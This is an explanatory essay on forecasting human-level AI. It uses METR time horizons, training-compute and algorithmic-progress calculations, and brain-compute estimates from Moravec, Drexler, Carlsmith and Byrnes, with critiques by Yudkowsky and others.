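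The longest horizons are also the least certain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could show its upper limit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger suite, but people had timed only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) updated the measurements with a suite that includes much longer tasks, but most of the suite's human times are estimates.

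Equal ratios of human time may also not be equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In the new fit, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, so the shape of a curve may come from the measure as much as from the models.

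### From a time horizon to FLOP

METR's chart plots time horizons against release dates, so converting a horizon into a compute requirement takes further assumptions. One possible assumption is that a system does human-level work if it has a 50% chance of completing a project that takes a person a working year, or 2,000 hours.

The calculation needs a starting point whose compute and horizon are both roughly known. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released in July 2025, is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and GPT-5, released a month later, had a horizon of about two hours. The calculation therefore assumes that a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP had a two-hour horizon in mid-2025. The target horizon is 1,000 times longer, which would take three years to reach if horizons grow tenfold a year.

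Next we need the inputs behind a year of progress. From GPT-3 in 2020 to Grok 4 in 2025, the compute of these large training runs grew about 4.4-fold a year. Suppose better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year. Together, these are worth a 13.2-fold increase in compute each year. If they account for all the growth in horizons, a developer who kept using the algorithms of mid-2025 would need:

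5 × 10^26 × 13.2^3 ≈ 10^30 FLOP

The table repeats the calculation with the older trend and with faster algorithmic progress. The last column gives the compute of the largest training run at the date when the trend reaches a working year. Algorithms will also have improved by then.

| Growth of the horizon | Algorithmic progress | FLOP with mid-2025 algorithms | Date reached | FLOP at that date |
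|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 10^30 | mid-2028 | 4 × 10^28 |
| 10-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 9 × 10^30 | mid-2028 | 4 × 10^28 |
| Doubles every 7 months | 3-fold a year | 2 × 10^33 | spring 2031 | 3 × 10^30 |
| Doubles every 7 months | 6-fold a year | 10^35 | spring 2031 | 3 × 10^30 |

If algorithms improved faster in the past, reaching human-level AI with mid-2025 algorithms takes more training compute. Algorithms would then account for more of the past progress on tasks and compute for less, so a developer who can't improve the algorithms needs more compute to make the same progress.

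Requiring higher reliability also raises the compute estimates. With k equal to 1, an 80% chance of completing a year-long project requires a 50% horizon of four years, and a 99% chance requires a 50% horizon of 99 years. In the first row, the training compute required rises to about 5 × 10^30 for 80% reliability and 2 × 10^32 for 99%.

The weakest assumption is that training compute and algorithms explain all the growth. According to Greenblatt, by August 2025 developers had finished several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, and none had brought a very large jump. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, attributes the recent speed-up to the growth of reinforcement learning. It predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending, because developers can then no longer expand it faster than their total budget. If so, the top two rows rely on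 a fast rate of progress that will not last three years.

### Why a compute requirement carries a date

Because better algorithms keep lowering the compute a task needs, a requirement in FLOP holds only for a given date. Here is how 10^30 FLOP would shrink at the two rates that Genewein and colleagues reported:

| Years later | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^30 | 10^30 |
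| 1 | 3 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^29 |
| 2 | 10^29 | 3 × 10^28 |
| 3 | 4 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^27 |
| 4 | 10^28 | 8 × 10^26 |
| 5 | 4 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^26 |

After five years, the faster rate lowers the requirement to less than the compute used to train Grok 4, while the slower rate leaves it at eight times that amount. A forecast that gives 10^30 FLOP without a year is compatible with either outcome.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives a separate estimate of the rate. Volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on the same hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements since May 2024 have made training 33 times faster, cutting it from about 45 minutes to under two. Over roughly two years, that is almost sixfold a year. But the contest measures time, so code that does the same arithmetic faster also counts as an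 improvement, and tricks that work on a small model may not work on a large one.

An annual rate also assumes that an improvement saves the same share of compute in every run, but the switch to Chinchilla's balance of model size and text saves a larger share in larger runs. Models sized by the old scaling laws were too large for their text, and the mismatch got worse as runs grew. The hundredfold saving the commenter saw at 10^27 FLOP would therefore be much smaller for a small run.

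Researchers disagree about how fast algorithms have improved lately. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and estimated that in October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* summarises an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find instead that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

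On the older trend, doubling the horizon took about 4.5 times as much compute, counting threefold algorithmic progress as extra compute. If that still holds, tenfold growth in a year needs a 150-fold increase. Larger training runs supply only a factor of 4.4, so the other factor of 34 must come from everything else, including algorithms, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. If those gains continued at 34-fold a year, a requirement of 10^30 FLOP would fall to 2 × 10^22 in five years, less than GPT-3 took. That is hard to believe, so either the recent pace is temporary or doubling the horizon now takes less compute.

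### Spending compute at run time

A developer can also train a smaller model and let it reason longer about each task or attempt it several times. Reasoning models were a large part of recent progress. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in his newsletter, using OpenAI's loss data, that the company's gains from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other work done after pretraining.

Running an agent repeatedly can substitute for training compute. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, seven attempts give a 52% chance that at least one succeeds. By the formula for p(t) with k = 1, an agent has a 10% chance of success on a task nine times as long as its horizon. Seven times the running compute would therefore extend the horizon ninefold. Achieving the same extension through training would take about 12 times the training compute, under the assumptions that led to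 10^30 FLOP.

Real agents gain less from retrying because their attempts are not independent. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying can therefore raise the share of tasks it completes to only about two-thirds. It also requires a way to identify the successful attempt. Automated tests can do this for code, but choosing the best of seven research plans is hard to automate.

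The trade-off between training compute and running compute also depends on how often people use the model, since developers train it only once. DeepSeek's model used about 1.9 × 10^16 FLOP per physics problem. Suppose its developer could cut a training run from 10^27 FLOP to 10^26 by using ten times as much compute on each problem. The extra running compute would equal the saving in training after about 5 billion problems. A model with a smaller workload should therefore get less training and more compute per problem. The tenfold exchange is only an illustration, and the true rate must vary from task to task.

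Using more compute to run a model eventually stops helping. METR ran six models with budgets of up to $10,000 each to speed up the already optimised code from the NanoGPT contest. It estimates that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement to this code. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved it by about 1% and 1.5%. For every model, people became better value at a budget of $3,300 or less. Larger budgets allowed more attempts, but the agents produced too few good ideas to make good use of them.

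### Does success on tests carry over to open-ended work?

A time horizon of 2,000 hours would be good evidence of human-level AI only if the tasks resembled what people do in a year of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that they also involve no other agents and rarely require careful use of a limited resource or carry a penalty for mistakes. He considers the sample of people METR timed on the tasks small and biased. METR acknowledges most of the differences between its tasks and ordinary work, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

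Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A plausible cause is that reinforcement learning is difficult to apply where nobody can quickly check the results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the recent acceleration in measures that focus on programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check.

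For its November update, METR tested models on some of that work. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. METR has too few of these tasks to fit a trend.

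OpenAI's own figures for its research staff, given in the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), show a similar gap. Agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These results imply a 50% horizon of at most three hours, about a thirteenth of the work week that GPT-6 Astra managed on METR's tasks.

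At 80% reliability the gap is wider. Naam calculates horizons of about 9 minutes from Google's internal data and 16 minutes from OpenAI's, while extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the gap arises because task length depends on who does the task. An expert who knows the project may work up to ten times faster than METR's contractors, so the same job counts as a shorter task inside a company. A full tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four for other causes.

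Other tests of finished work also show that passing a check is easier than satisfying an employer. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that project maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark. Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard expected of an employee. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% even on ARC-AGI-3, which uses puzzles designed to be unfamiliar to test how efficiently a system learns new environments. It scored only 62.7% without OpenAI's own supporting software. The test's organisers said that even a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

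If horizons on real work are always a thirteenth of those on METR's tasks, the requirement of 10^30 FLOP rises about 18-fold, to 2 × 10^31. That would delay the date by little more than a year. But this correction assumes a constant ratio, and by Naam's figures the gap has roughly tripled since June. Agents are also improving at real work, since the success rates in OpenAI's records doubled between March and the autumn. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, which makes the true rate of improvement hard to measure.

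### Ranking brains and networks together

Since no test clearly marks the human level, one could try placing the brain on the compute axis. A 2022 forum post compares eight brains or brain regions with nine neural networks in this way. It multiplies the operations a system performs each second by the time it spends learning, and treats the product as a rough measure of intelligence. The product is 10^17 operations for a honey bee, 4 × 10^19 for Deep Speech 2, 2 × 10^21 for a cat, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 and 10^25 for a human. The author found that this order matched an informal ranking of the systems' abilities, and gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032.

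Compute alone clearly isn't enough to produce intelligence. The post's table includes mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which used more operations than any brain and produced no intelligence. The author limits the claim to flexible and efficient learning systems. The table also places a lizard just below a speech recogniser, and it is difficult to say whether the recogniser is more intelligent.

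The networks' totals come from their training runs, but for brains the post returns to the bottom-up method of counting synapses. For the human brain, the author starts with 2 × 10^14 synapses and an average of about one spike per second, or roughly 10^14 operations per second. He treats this as equivalent to perhaps 10^16 FLOP/s on current hardware and multiplies by 10^9 seconds, or about 30 years. Without the hundredfold conversion, a human lifetime comes to 10^23 operations, which is less than GPT-3's total. The animals' figures contain a similar factor, because the author assumes that their synapses operate 100 times a second. Removing this factor from every brain's estimate would leave the brains' order unchanged but lower their totals a hundredfold relative to the networks'. The forecast for human-level AI relies on comparing brains with networks, so it depends on a conversion from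 spikes to FLOP that nobody has measured.

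## What happened after computers reached the estimated levels?

Moravec estimated the human brain's computing power at about 10^14 instructions per second, and Drexler and Carlsmith both thought 10^15 FLOP/s would probably be enough to match it. Computers passed both levels years ago, so we can compare the estimates with what happened next.

### When the hardware arrived

The first computer to reach 10^14 FLOP/s was BlueGene/L, a supercomputer at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. In March 2005 it ran at 135.3 trillion FLOP/s, according to *NNSA/LLNL supercomputer breaks computing record* (2005). The Los Alamos National Laboratory's fact sheet *Roadrunner* (2008) dates the first sustained 10^15 FLOP/s to 26 May 2008. Supercomputers therefore covered the tenfold difference between the two estimates in only about three years. Cheaper machines took much longer to reach these speeds.

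| Machine | Date | Speed (FLOP/s) | Number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueGene/L | March 2005 | 1.4 × 10^14 | 64-bit |
| Roadrunner | May 2008 | 10^15 | 64-bit |
| NVIDIA's $150,000 laboratory machine | 2017 | 9.6 × 10^14 | 16-bit |
| Gaming computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card | January 2023 | 8.3 × 10^13 | 32-bit |

These speeds are not quite comparable. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, and the NVIDIA machine reached only about 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic. Neural networks run well on short numbers, so the 16-bit figure is more relevant to AI. The best graphics chips of 2022 reached about 10^15 FLOP/s at low precision. The supercomputer speeds were also measured on a standard test, while the other two are theoretical maximums.

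In November 2005, after engineers had doubled BlueGene/L's speed to 280.6 trillion FLOP/s, eWeek's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* described it as nearly three times as fast as the average human brain. That implies the brain runs at about 10^14 FLOP/s, the same figure as Moravec's estimate. But nobody had a program that could make BlueGene/L do what a brain does.

### Moravec's predictions

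Several times, Moravec predicted when hardware would match his then-current estimate of the brain's computing power. He recalled the earlier predictions in 2004, and the later ones come from his 1998 paper.

| Made in | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | 10^12 in a supercomputer in about 20 years, given enough effort | Supercomputers reached it by 1998 |
| 1980s | 10^13 in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 | A high-end gaming chip reached it by 2017 |
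| 1998 | More than 10^14 in a supercomputer within a decade | BlueGene/L reached it in 2005 |
| 1998 | 10^14 in a machine costing about $1,000 in the 2020s | The RTX 4090, with a launch price of $1,599, came close in 2022 |

This is a very good record for such long-range forecasts. The last row slightly overstates the forecast's accuracy, because Moravec counted the instructions of a general-purpose computer, whereas a graphics card reaches its rated speed only when it can do tens of thousands of operations at once.

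Moravec's forecasts of what machines would do were less accurate. In 2000, he expected that broadly competent robots, able to do almost any simple chore, might exist by 2010. They would need only 5,000 MIPS, which he estimated was about as much as a lizard has. Research robots already had 1,000 MIPS, and their computing power was doubling every year, so they should have passed 5,000 MIPS by about 2003. No such robot was on sale in 2010.

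In 2004, several supercomputers could already do more than 10^13 operations per second, but the self-navigating vehicles that Moravec's company was building used computers that did about 10^9. The landmark image-recognition program came in 2012, four years after Roadrunner. By 2017, when a laboratory could buy 10^15 FLOP/s of computing power, neural networks could label photographs, transcribe speech and translate text. When a gaming computer came close to 10^14 FLOP/s, the best public language models could handle software tasks that take a person about 30 seconds.

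Moravec explained some of this delay by arguing that AI improves as researchers get access to faster computers, and that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one human when millions of humans were available. In a 1998 exchange hosted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer. If so, he suggested, firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers would greatly speed it up.

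Limited access to powerful computers may well explain why human-level AI wasn't built before 2017, but it can't explain why it hasn't been built since, because AI companies have had far more than 10^15 FLOP/s and a strong incentive to use it.

### Yudkowsky's criticism

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of AI, had believed in the 1970s that existing computers were fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a more general argument in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written largely as an imaginary conversation with Moravec. He argued that the arrival of AGI depends on three things:

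- how much computing power is available
- how much people know about building AI
- how much computing power AGI would require at each level of knowledge

Only hardware speed follows a curve that anyone can extend, and that isn't enough to predict when computers will be fast enough for AGI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fastest computer does 10^14 FLOP/s in 2005 and gets ten times faster every three years, while better methods cut the requirement tenfold every six years. If AGI would have taken 10^20 FLOP/s with the methods of 2005, computers reach the requirement in 2017. If it would have taken 10^26, they reach it in 2029. The hardware curve is the same in both cases, and nobody in 2005 could have known which requirement was right.

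Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec expects strong AI in about 2010, when supercomputers should reach 10^13. They had already passed that level by June 2005, when the TOP500 (2005) supercomputer ranking listed NEC's Earth Simulator at 3.6 × 10^13, so the 2008 date given in a footnote is too late. The earlier date helps Yudkowsky's argument, since AGI still didn't follow.

He did not think the brain estimates were too low, and he was confident that someone who knew enough could build a human-level mind with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. One reason is that neurons are slow. Most fire no more than about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of operations at once. A fast processor can do the same operations one after another, but a slow parallel machine can't always keep up with a fast sequential one. This is a reasonable argument about what is possible,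 though it applies less well to graphics chips, which also get most of their speed from doing many things at once.

### Bounds and dates

The best reply is that a hardware estimate can be useful without giving a date. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, made this argument in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* to defend a related forecast, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report. The report used the brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI and when someone could afford it.

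Karnofsky agreed that compute probably wasn't the only obstacle. But he thought that once even the largest plausible training runs became affordable, people would have decades, and strong incentives, to remove the other obstacles. He therefore gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060 and would have found it hard to defend a probability below 25%. Yudkowsky doubted even this kind of bound, because nobody knew whether the assumed design would work at any size.

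The reply is stronger for some estimates than for others. Carlsmith warned against using his figure to predict when AI would arrive, and Drexler gave no date at all. But Moravec expected AI to keep pace with hardware, so the criticism applies to him.

Bio Anchors underestimated algorithmic progress, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Cotra predicted the growth in spending and the fall in hardware prices fairly well, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the measured rate was about 200%. Counting better algorithms as extra compute, she expected compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it actually grew 10.7-fold. At those rates, six years of real progress equal about eleven years of the progress she forecast. Putting the measured rates into a later version of the model moves its date for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

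This partly supports both sides. The biggest error was in the growth of knowledge, which Yudkowsky had said was much harder to measure than computing power. But researchers could measure it reasonably well once they had a few years of data, and the completely new approach to AI that he expected had not appeared.

### Why the software came so much later

The delay makes more sense if we separate running a system from training it. BlueGene/L could perform 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s by the end of 2005. Here is how long it would have needed, at full speed, to train some later systems:

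| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on BlueGene/L |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Speech 2 (2015) | 2.6 × 10^19 | 26 hours |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 34 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 56,000 years |

The fastest computer of 2005 could have trained the speech recogniser of 2015 in about a day. For that task, researchers mainly lacked the method, the 12,000 hours of transcribed recordings and access to the machine, rather than computing power.

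Language models are different, because even someone who had the complete design of GPT-3 in 2005 would have needed until about 2039 to train it. So if broad abilities take a lot of training, we should expect a long delay after the hardware to run a system arrives. Such a delay doesn't show whether 10^14 or 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to run the finished system.

An article from the Foresight Institute had raised the possibility that the "secret sauce" of AI would arrive only after human-level processing power had become cheap and plentiful. People call this a hardware overhang, because one discovery could then turn many existing computers into capable AI systems at once.

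### Byrnes's gaming computer

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks such an overhang already exists. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an RTX 4090 could run a human-level AGI at human speed. By "human-level", he meant able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate was for three years after the method becomes widely known, when people have had time to make it efficient.

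Byrnes started from Carlsmith's estimate of how many signals cross the brain's synapses each second. He used the lower values, 10^13 to 10^14, and counted one FLOP per signal. He considered 10^14 FLOP/s very conservative, because a programmer who understood the brain's methods could use them directly instead of simulating neurons. At the time, the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 3,600 times what the card can do.

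Memory is the weaker part of the argument. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of useful information. The card reads 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all of that 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so 100 gigabytes would not fit, and reading it all would take a tenth of a second. Byrnes kept his 75% estimate, having already argued that people don't use most of what they know at any given moment. His biggest worry was that researchers might miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with far more compute.

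Nobody has built the system he described, but the same computer can now do much more than it could in January 2023. Qwen 3.8 27B, the open-weight model that scored within a point of a model with 753 billion parameters, takes up about 13.5 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in four bits. It would fit on the card, which could generate at most about 74 tokens a second, or eleven times the speed of conversation. That would use only about 5% of the card's arithmetic capacity. Storing the parameters in four bits reduces accuracy somewhat, and the model does not match von Neumann's abilities. The hardware is unchanged, so the whole improvement comes from better methods and more training.

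### Has AI arrived with superhuman speed?

We can begin to test Drexler's forecast that when software with broad abilities eventually appears, "substantially superhuman computational capacity" will come with it. In other words, affordable machines would run the software much faster than a human thinks, or run many copies at human speed.

Formalising a mathematical proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step, which is slow work for people. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) reports that dozens of agents took 24 days to formalise a larger proof, the classification of finite simple groups, whose human version runs to about 15,000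 pages.

A team led by the mathematician Georges Gonthier took six years, until 2012, to formalise one important part of the same classification, a proof of about 250 pages. Axiom's agents worked through pages more than 5,000 times as fast. This overstates the agents' advantage, because Gonthier's team also had to build much of the groundwork that later projects could reuse.

We don't know how much hardware the two projects used, so we can only guess at the speed per machine. Suppose 50 agents each generate 100 tokens a second with a model the size of Kimi K3. Together they would perform about 10^15 FLOP/s (1 PFLOP/s), the same as Drexler's machine. Even if the projects used 100 times as much computing power, each 1 PFLOP/s of hardware would still have worked about 50 times as fast as Gonthier's whole team.

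*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that a model working with one researcher found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. At the 1.4 to 7 × 10^16 FLOP per dollar implied by Kimi K3's prices, the model performed 1.4 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP. If it worked continuously, it averaged 6 to 32 PFLOP/s, well above the 1 PFLOP/s of Drexler's reference machine, which would have needed 16 to 81 days. That is still much less than two years, although nobody knows how many hours the human reviewers spent.

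Other tasks show no sign of superhuman speed. For example, a model the size of Kimi K3 would need most of a 1 PFLOP/s machine to keep up with one person in Guo and colleagues' vision tests.

Drexler's forecast is also about software with broad abilities, and leading researchers think such software is still to come. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reported that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. Digg (November 2026) reported that his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%. Both have a stake in the technology, but their forecasts at least show that they don't think today's systems qualify.

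The forecast therefore looks right for work that machines already do well, especially mathematics and programming. We don't yet know whether it is right for other work, and the abilities that machines gain last may need the most compute.

### Could anything prove the estimates wrong?

One working program would prove that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, but years without one can't disprove it, because someone may still find one. Taken alone, the claim therefore implies nothing about what would happen after 2008, and nothing that did happen refutes it.

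An estimate becomes testable when someone adds a condition or a date. Moravec's predictions were testable, and the ones about hardware came true while the one about robots failed. Drexler would be wrong if the first broadly capable system ran slower than a person on every machine a laboratory could afford.

Byrnes's version is the most exact. If researchers know how to build a von Neumann-level AGI and three years later still need a room full of chips to run one, then a gaming computer was not enough in the sense he meant. If the first AGI arrives on Hassabis's dates, is already at von Neumann's level, and has its design made public, researchers would know in about 2031 or 2032.
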